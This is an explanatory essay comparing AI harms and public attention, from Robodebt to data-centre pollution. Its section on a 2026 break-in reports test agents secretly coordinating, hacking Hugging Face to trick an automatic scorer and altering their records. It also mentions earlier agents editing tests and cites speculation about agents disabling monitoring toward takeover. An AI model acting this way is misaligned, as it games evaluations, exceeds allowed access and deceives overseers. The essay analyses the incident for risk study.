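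Without the software, the policy behind Robodebt would have harmed perhaps a few per cent as many people. In the Netherlands, a family's expected loss was the chance of a check, times the chance that officials found a fault, times the amount they then demanded. The model affected mainly the chance of a check. Without it, officials would have chosen families in some other way, and the harsh rules would still have ruined many of them. Software therefore caused a larger share of the harm in Australia than in the Netherlands, although only the Dutch system used what most people would call AI. The Dutch model did put low-income and foreign families at greater risk than others, which is a harm even if the total number of victims would have been similar without it.

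Any list of AI harms therefore depends on how it defines AI. The European Union's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so its definition would probably cover the Dutch model but leave out Robodebt and the 433,000 people it affected. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes Robodebt. But a definition that covered any automated decision would also include the hospital computer in Sheffield that misjudged pregnancies because of the year-2000 bug, which few people would call AI.

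A more informative list would cover automated harms broadly and record for each whether the software learned from data, what it decided, and which human check it replaced. Researchers studying only machine learning could then leave out Robodebt, while a welfare agency could study all these cases. These details also affect the remedy, since a more accurate model would have spared some Dutch parents a check but would not have helped a mother who was €200 short of receipts once officials had opened her file.

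## Loss of control over AI, a feared harm without a record

Robodebt had hundreds of thousands of victims before the Australian government admitted a mistake. Loss of control over AI, by contrast, has not yet killed anyone, but the heads of the leading AI companies have warned about it and governments have discussed it at length.

Loss of control would mean that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend, and that people can no longer correct or stop them. In the worst case, humanity would die out or permanently lose the power to decide its own future. People who fear this outcome argue that developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, which is not always the behaviour they want. On this view, a capable system with an unintended aim has a reason to hide it and resist shutdown, because being discovered or shut down would stop it from achieving that aim. They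 also argue that companies are handing more of their work to AI, including research on the next models, which leaves fewer people in a position to notice the problem.

### Experts who warn and experts who doubt

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work laid the foundations of modern AI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, goes much further in a 2025 book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

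AI researchers as a group are less sure. A 2023 survey asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this question. At least half of them therefore said 5% or less, and the upper half must have averaged at least 27% to produce that mean, so the respondents were deeply divided.

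Experts were mostly calmer than the public about nuclear power, but many of the people building AI are alarmed by it. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 also feared their own work, and they stopped the experiments in question. The companies whose heads signed the 2023 statement, however, kept building more powerful models, usually arguing that a less careful competitor would otherwise build them first.

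Some critics think the warnings serve the companies. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes a June 2023 *Nature* editorial which argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. This suspicion is reasonable for a chief executive, but it explains Hinton's warnings less well, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The warnings have also helped the companies' opponents. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley used them in September 2026 to support an inquiry into OpenAI.

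Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who studied election deepfakes, object to the forecast itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, whose effects took decades to spread because organisations had to change how they worked. They argue that while AI spreads, people can keep control by familiar means, such as limiting what a system can reach, monitoring it and being able to switch it off. On this view, nobody has to solve the harder problem of giving a machine exactly the right aims. Much of the disagreement is about whether such controls would work against a system that looks for ways around them.

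### Public opinion and the dread factor

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

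Slovic's 1987 map of 81 hazards does not include AI, so the position of loss of control has to be inferred from its traits. People who fear it describe it as involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, and it is uncontrollable by definition. It is also new, hard to observe and poorly understood, even by the people who build the systems. These traits would put it near nuclear war on the dread factor and near recombinant DNA on the unknown factor, so the two-factor model implies that few things should alarm people more.

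For years, the possibility of losing control over AI caused little alarm. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public on AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 4,800 Americans to rate different outcomes of AI (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Respondents rated a catastrophe as much less likely than present harms such as bias and misinformation, but about equal in impact. These ratings suggest why people might not dread an AI catastrophe, since the dread factor describes how bad an outcome would be and people have little reason to dread something they don't expect to happen.

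Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied the theory of social amplification to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They reported in 2020 that people began to associate AI with existential risk in late 2014, and that this came from public statements by experts rather than from any disaster.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools and little human direction. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described the test at a Senate hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be working separately, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company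 that hosts AI models and datasets.

According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test. They had already found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. OpenAI did not know about the attack until about a week after it happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

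The direct harm was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and some of the company's credentials but, as far as the company could tell, had not tampered with any public models. The company later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

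The official response was much larger than the damage. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported the government's interest two days after OpenAI's admission. On 3 August the House cybersecurity committee asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing (Reuters, *US House panel seeks briefing on OpenAI's AI agent security breach*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In late September a legal advocacy group sued to stop OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit meritless.

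California sued on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI had misled the public about safety and that its practices were a public nuisance. The state wants a court to order changes, make the company give up any profits from those practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that House Democrats were planning investigations and new rules. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing the laws it already had.

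Like Three Mile Island, the event did little direct harm but had high signal value. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told the Senate hearing, "These are our warning shots."

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, went further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compared the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests so that they would pass. Taking that cheating as the starting point, she felt the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then disable the monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company and eventually governments came to depend on them. She also fears that later systems will hide their tracks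 too well to give another clear warning.

A sceptic can point out that the agents were trying to pass a test, and that nothing in these accounts suggests they were seeking power over people. They were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, closed the hole and replaced its credentials, which are ordinary security measures. That supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that familiar defences can limit the damage. But their argument also relies on developers monitoring their systems, and a leading developer failed to notice 700 agents attacking another company.

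How far the incident should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if the warnings were wrong. Suppose a person gave the warnings a 10% chance of being right. Suppose also that such an incident had an 80% chance of happening by now if they were right and a 30% chance if they were wrong. The incident would then raise the 10% to about 23%. But if careless testing made the 30% chance 60% instead, the 10% would rise only to about 13%.

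The American public does not seem to have changed its general view of AI. In September, 53% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. But a question about daily life may be a poor measure of fear about a distant catastrophe.

### What a clean record can prove

Statisticians have a standard way to set an upper limit on risk from a record without disasters. Suppose that every trial of a technology has the same chance *p* of disaster, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a disaster, one can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is below about 1 in 100 per trial.

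The *Challenger* disaster of 1986, one of Price's examples, shows how weak such evidence can be. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which showed only that the risk was probably below about 1 in 8 per flight. NASA's managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, which would have taken about 300,000 safe flights to support. The record was compatible with both their estimate and that of engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

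The 25th flight also tested the shuttle under different conditions, because *Challenger* took off in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned the day before that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed and all seven crew members died.

For AI, it is not obvious what to count as a trial. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four years ago. If each year is a trial, the clean record rules out only an annual risk above about 53% (by the exact formula, since the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few trials). If each conversation is a trial, there are billions of trials and the limit on the risk of each is tiny. But after *n* conversations without a disaster, the limit of 3/*n* still allows for up to three disasters in the next *n*.

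The larger problem is that developers replace their models every few months, so most of the record concerns systems that are no longer the most capable. Years of harmless chatbot conversations provided little evidence that hundreds of agents would cooperate to break into a company. Hobbhahn told the Senate that AI companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, and today's record provides little evidence of how those would behave.

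A clean record is more useful if AI improves in small steps, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, because problems should then appear in mild forms first. The best evidence would then come from counting near misses, as American nuclear regulators have done since 1979. The public cannot easily count near misses in AI. California says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27. Senator Andy Kim raised a similar concern at the hearing, saying that companies may never report many incidents.

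### Expected harm when the probabilities are guesses

Expected harm gives weight to disasters that have not happened yet. About eight billion people are alive, so a 5% chance of extinction, the median in the 2023 survey, is an expected loss of 400 million lives. (The survey question also covered a permanent loss of human power, which would not necessarily kill everyone.) To decide what to do, one also needs to know how much a measure would help. Suppose that a $10 billion safety programme would cut the risk by a fiftieth, for example from 5% to 4.9%:

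| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 160,000 | $62,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 16,000 | $625,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 16 | $625 million |

The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that standard, the programme would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above about 1 in 200,000. So even someone who thinks the researchers' median estimate is 1,000 times too high should support it, provided it would reduce the risk as much as assumed.

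Kapoor and Narayanan argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory for predicting it, so estimates rest only on personal judgement. Forecasters' records on ordinary questions don't show that they are good at judging very rare events. The 400 million in the table is based on the 5% estimate, so it is no more reliable.

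Price replies that the difference is one of degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and people who manage risks often have to use rough, disputed estimates from experts. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it relies on an estimate that the risk is low.

Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity. People therefore need to be almost certain before they dismiss the danger, but not before they call for it to be investigated.

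A common objection to this kind of reasoning is that it would let people forbid almost anything by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Price accepts the objection in general, and says the answer must depend partly on the expertise of the people giving the warning. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny.

Price's argument is convincing as a reason to study the risk and spend moderate sums on reducing it, but less so as a condition for building AI at all. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets his limit would take about 30 million trials without a disaster, and nobody could run that many. Some precautions also have large costs or might not work. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet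 so heavily, would let AI agents operate freely. They disagree about how much a pause would reduce the risk, which matters as much to the calculation as the size of the risk.

### The distraction claim

In 2023 it became common to claim that attention to extinction risk from AI reduces attention to AI's present harms. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry was practical for welfare claimants with false debts, because officials had already been slow to notice their problem.

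Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either catastrophic risks from AI, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in a single style so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome was and how large its impact would be, though not every experiment included all three questions.

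Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of its ability to cause present harms did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points.

The second experiment, with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, gave some support to the distraction claim. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance, and after they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual standard of significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051). In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans, the same rating was 0.11 points higher among people who had read about catastrophe, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The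 simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points, so if reading about catastrophe does reduce concern about present harms, the effect is probably small.

These experiments measured what individuals thought shortly after reading five headlines. They did not measure news coverage, budgets or laws, where risks are more likely to compete because money and parliamentary time are limited. During the pandemic, people paid less attention to the climate without worrying less about it. Hoes and Gilardi's results are consistent with AI risks working the same way, but they do not show whether the risks compete for attention.

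The evidence from laws and grants is mixed, but most of it counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the 2023 extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. That was more than its three earlier grants to the group combined. Britain's AI Safety Summit that November fits the claim better, since three of its four discussions of risks concerned catastrophic dangers. None of these cases shows how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had talked about extinction.

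Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought that distraction had appeared neither in individuals' opinions nor among the groups that campaign for new laws.

Price thinks the two concerns should support each other, because the same institutions will have to govern both. The Hugging Face case is a small example. California is suing over the behaviour of runaway AI agents under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which were not written for AI.

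### Which messages move people

Fear of extinction would compete poorly for attention if it moved few people to act. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

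Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond poorly to dangers unconnected to their own lives. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through three years of warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

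The method measures only which messages people prefer to others. A message about existential risk could rank last of six and still persuade many people, and nobody in the test had to sign a petition or call a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised public concern about nuclear war. They argue that it did so because viewers knew the photographs of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, while an AI takeover has no precedent.

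A longer argument can have more effect, at least on people willing to listen. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, where Soares spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections for about 50. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

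That audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and the speaker, Soares, had co-written the study, so the result is a poor guide to how the general public would respond. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Repeating it now would show whether messages about losing control of AI persuade more people when there is a real event to cite.

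## How attention is divided among AI risks

Tests of campaign messages show which AI risks hold people's interest when the risks are presented side by side, but they don't measure how much attention each risk gets in ordinary life. Journalists, researchers and the public each divide their attention differently. Judging whether they divide it well is harder for AI than for causes of death, because most records of AI harm come from news reports.

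### News coverage

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles about AI that national outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's model GPT-4o identified the negative effects that each article reported and sorted them into categories. Of about 43,000 articles, 16,312 reported at least one such effect.

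Half of these articles (50.6%) covered risks classed as societal, mainly damage to jobs and the economy (25.3%) and the use of AI to deceive people, especially in politics (18.5%). A third covered legal risks and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.24% of the articles (roughly 1,200), and environmental risks in 1.86% (roughly 300). An article could count in several categories.

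Press coverage of extinction has not displaced coverage of other AI risks. But many of the "societal" articles were forecasts about jobs that AI might take, so the figures mix present harms with feared ones.

The researchers also checked the model's sorting of 1,060 effects against their own and found 14.6% of its choices plainly wrong. They reported results only for the six of twelve categories in which the model found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Technical failures were not among those six, so the study cannot show how much coverage an AI system gets when it breaks down.

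The AI risks that news media emphasize vary by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries into seven broad categories of AI risk. Economic, social and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use appeared least often in American articles (31.1%) and most often in Australian ones (38.6%).

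In the United States, right-wing outlets devoted a smaller share of articles than left-wing outlets to economic, social and environmental harm (25.7% against 36.7%) and a larger share to discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%). On discrimination, right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported that mortgage software discriminated against applicants of colour. On safety, right-wing outlets wrote about AI destroying humanity, and left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. This fits Douglas and Wildavsky's idea that groups fear what threatens their own way of life, although the right-wing sample was only about 460 articles.

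### Research and public opinion

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify AI risks, and sorted them into 24 types. AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes made up 7% of the risks and appeared in 49% of the documents. Environmental harm made up 4% and appeared in 38%. Researchers therefore gave the environment more weight relative to loss of control than journalists did.

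Only 7% of the documents, or about five, mentioned risks from AI agents interacting with one another. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents that were supposed to work separately cooperated, was an example. It also happened during a test, and only 13% of the listed risks arise before a system's release.

These counts are a weak measure of research effort. A risk that one author splits into ten parts counts ten times, and the repository does not measure how many people or how much money go into studying each risk. Slattery and colleagues also note that they could not record how likely or severe the risks are.

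The best-known ranking of public fears comes from Chapman University in California, which surveys Americans every year. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process ranked third in 2026, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, and AI hurting the environment came just below high medical bills, which were 18th. People who used AI a lot worried about it less.

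Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) ranks fears by the share of people who say they are afraid or very afraid, which does not show how strongly each person feels. The shares are also close together, with only about six points between the fears in second place (58.9%) and tenth place (52.7%). The ranking therefore does not prove that AI frightens people more than a relative's terminal illness, as Tangermann (2026) claims in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*.

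The questions seem to have changed too. In the 2025 list, the only entry under artificial intelligence was AI replacing people at work, which 49.2% feared. AI may have jumped into the top ten partly because researchers asked about it in more ways. Many people also worry about extinction when pollsters ask about it directly. In a September 2026 *Politico* poll, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

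The table sets the three measures side by side. The categories do not match exactly, so only large differences mean much.

| Risk | Share of news articles on AI harms, 2022–24 | Share of risks that researchers list | Chapman ranking, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 4% | 7th |
| Deception and political manipulation | 18.5% | 6% | 3rd |
| Loss of control and extinction | 7.24% | 7% | no figure |
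| Environment | 1.86% | 4% | just below 18th |

The public's ranking of AI risks looks more like the journalists' than the researchers', since both the public and journalists put politics and the economy well ahead of the environment. As with causes of death, it is unclear whether news coverage shaped these fears or followed them.

### Records of harm that come from the news

The next step is to compare these shares with the harm each risk has done, as Our World in Data did for causes of death. Two public collections that look suited to this are the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor, which lists about 17,600 incidents and hazards.

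According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the database accepts an event only if editors can tell what happened, to whom and in what setting, and if the harm probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true, and they file all reports about one event as a single incident.

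AI incident databases can record a wrongful arrest or a fraud with a cloned voice, but their rules exclude harm that shows up only as a slightly higher death rate. If a data centre's demand for electricity keeps a coal plant running, nobody can name the people who die of heart disease as a result, so there is no event to submit. Incident counts also don't reflect how many people were harmed, since one entry can cover a single victim or, as with Australia's Robodebt scheme, hundreds of thousands.

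The OECD's monitor relies on Event Registry, a service that gathers news articles and groups those about the same event, so a harm that no journalist has reported cannot appear in the monitor.

Comparing news coverage with either collection therefore partly compares the news with itself. Suppose AI-made fakes and faulty benefit decisions each harm 1,000 people a year, but journalists report 100 cases of fakes and only ten of benefit errors. A database built from their articles will hold 100 records of fakes and ten of benefit errors. Anyone who compares the coverage with that database will find that fakes have ten times as many articles and ten times as many recorded cases, and will conclude that journalists cover the two risks in proportion to the harm they cause.

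*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that sampling bias heavily affects the AI Incident Database's statistics. The paper uses the database to compare similar incidents that did and did not draw a response, which is a sounder use because it does not require a complete count. The MIT AI Risk Repository also runs a tracker in which a language model grades the severity of the database's incidents, but grading cannot add incidents that nobody submitted.

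Better evidence comes from institutions that look for harm whether or not it is in the news. An Australian court set out how many people Robodebt had affected and how much money the government had taken. The Dutch data protection authority examined the childcare risk model. Hospitals and death registries record illness even when nobody has written about its cause. Some industries must also report their own failures. US law requires this of aviation companies, according to the AI Incident Database's own history, and since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required reports of crashes involving automated driving systems.

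Each of these sources has gaps. Courts hear only from people who sue, often years after the harm. Death certificates list a disease but seldom its cause. Auditors can look only where they have authority. But these gaps differ from those in news coverage, so a harm that appears in several of these sources is probably real, and one prominent only in the news deserves a closer look.

### What would count as misallocation

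Even perfect records would not show how to divide attention, because attention should not be proportional to harm. People may be unable to do much about a large harm, or enough of them may already be working on it. A smaller harm may have an easy remedy that nobody has tried.

A better standard is that the last unit of attention should reduce expected harm by the same amount wherever it goes. Let *aᵢ* be the attention that risk *i* gets, for example in inspectors or research hours, and let *Hᵢ(aᵢ)* be the expected harm that remains. The aim is to make *H₁(a₁)* + *H₂(a₂)* + … as small as possible with a fixed total of attention. If each extra unit helps less than the one before, the best division satisfies

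−*H₁′(a₁)* = −*H₂′(a₂)* = … = *λ*

for every risk that gets any attention. Here −*Hᵢ′* is the harm that one more unit would prevent, and *λ* is the common value. A risk should get no attention only if even the first unit would prevent less than *λ*. Attention is misallocated whenever moving a unit from one risk to another would lower the total.

Suppose a regulator has 100 inspectors to divide between two hazards. Without inspections, hazard A would kill 900 people a year and hazard B 300. B's faults are easier to fix, so *a* inspectors on A prevent 10√*a* deaths a year, while *b* inspectors on B prevent 20√*b*. One more inspector prevents about 5/√*a* deaths on A or 10/√*b* on B. The regulator prevents the most deaths when these are equal, which happens when *b* is four times *a*, with 20 inspectors on A and 80 on B.

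| Division of inspectors | On A | On B | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to harm | 75 | 25 | 187 |
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 212 |
| Last inspector equally useful | 20 | 80 | 224 |

Under the proportional division, the last inspector assigned to A prevents about 0.6 deaths and the last assigned to B prevents two. In this example, B should get four times as much attention as A, although it kills a third as many people. With other numbers, A could deserve more, so death counts and shares of news coverage can't show that attention is misallocated without an estimate of what more attention would achieve.

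### Water and air pollution from data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, are a practical test because researchers can estimate their consumption fairly well.

Heatmap, a news outlet that covers climate and energy, reviewed local disputes over American data centres and reported in January 2026 that opponents raised water more often than any other issue, in over 40% of contested projects. A 2024 calculation that GPT-4 uses about half a litre of water to write a 100-word email also spread widely. Google's 2025 figure for a typical text request to its Gemini model was 0.26 millilitres, about 2,000 times less. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the older one was for a different model and a longer answer, and it included water used to generate the electricity, which Google left out.

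Data centres use a modest amount of water nationally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres for cooling in 2023, while American golf courses used about 2,100 billion litres in 2020. Generating the data centres' electricity consumed roughly another 800 billion litres, but much of that evaporated from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated the worldwide total for data centres at only about 560 billion litres, which shows how much the estimates depend on what researchers count.

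Concern over data centres' water use is sound in places with a small supply, even if national totals are reassuring. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that about two-thirds of the American data centres built or planned since 2022 were in places already short of water. Cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when rivers and reservoirs are often low.

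Electricity is the larger national issue. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity, and projected 325 to 580 TWh by 2028. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh in 2025 and expects that to reach about 1,000 TWh by 2030. Some of that power comes from burning coal and gas, which releases fine particles into the air.

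Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and colleagues estimated how this pollution might affect Americans' health, using much the same method that researchers use for coal plants. They calculated that by 2030 American data centres could cause as many as 1,300 premature deaths and about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms a year, at a cost of nearly $20 billion. The deaths account for about $17 billion of that, at roughly $13 million each.

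The estimate is plausible, though it depends on how fast data centres grow and which power plants supply them. At the electricity use projected for 2028, it implies two to four deaths per TWh. That is around a tenth of the rate for German coal, and American power plants burn much less coal than gas.

Water is hard to value in the same terms. At about $6 per thousand gallons, a fairly typical American rate, the cooling water used in 2023 would have cost roughly $100 million. Doubling that for growth and multiplying by ten for scarcity gives $2 billion, a tenth of the projected health cost. The factor of ten is a guess and would be too low for a town whose wells run dry.

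Americans also seem to worry less about air pollution in general than about polluted drinking water. In Chapman University's 2025 survey, 48.3% feared air pollution and 54.5% feared pollution of drinking water, and according to Tangermann fewer people listed air pollution in 2026. Neither question was about data centres, but the answers suggest that particles from a distant power plant will get little attention, as coal smoke does.

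By the rule above, the size of the harm to health does not determine where the next hour of attention should go. In a dry town, a council can often get a company to use recycled water or build elsewhere, so an hour spent on water may achieve a great deal. In other places, the better target is probably the power supply, which gets less attention and is estimated to do more harm. Focusing on water everywhere can backfire, because cooling systems that evaporate less water usually need more electricity. In a region with plenty of rain and coal-fired power, a campaign to save water could worsen air pollution.

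### Where the rule runs into trouble

Attention is harder to reassign than inspectors. Dropping a story about water does not gain an editor readers for one about fine particles. A public body may also have little freedom to shift its budget, as the US Environmental Protection Agency found in the 1980s. The rule is most useful to people who control a fixed budget, such as research funders. The general public may find it easier to add a concern than to replace one, since worry about one danger does not always reduce worry about another.

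A more basic objection is that some wrongs cannot be measured by adding up harm. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after facial recognition software wrongly matched her photograph. One wrongful arrest barely changes any national total, yet most people would say it deserved an inquiry. The same goes for the use of nationality in the Dutch risk model.

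One reply is to treat rights as limits that no total can override, and to apply the rule to whatever attention is left. This is reasonable, but enforcing rights also takes attention, so investigators still have to choose which violations to pursue first. The rule can also account for fairness by giving more weight to harm to people who are already badly off, though somebody would have to choose the weights. Such weighting would matter for data centres, because Ren and colleagues estimated that the health cost per household could be up to 200 times higher in the worst-affected communities than in the least affected.

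The most serious difficulty in deciding how much attention loss of control should get is that people disagree about its probability. Suppose hazard B in the example is a possible disaster, so the number of deaths an inspector can expect to prevent there increases with its probability. A regulator who thinks B is half as likely as it is will divide the inspectors equally and prevent 212 deaths instead of 224, about 5% fewer. One who thinks B is a tenth as likely as it is will assign it only four inspectors and prevent about 138 deaths, 38% fewer.

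Moderate errors therefore do little harm, but estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction can differ by a factor of thousands. Two people can then apply the rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions about how to divide a research budget. In that case, some of the most useful attention goes to evidence that could narrow the range, such as a full count of the times AI companies have lost control of agents in testing.
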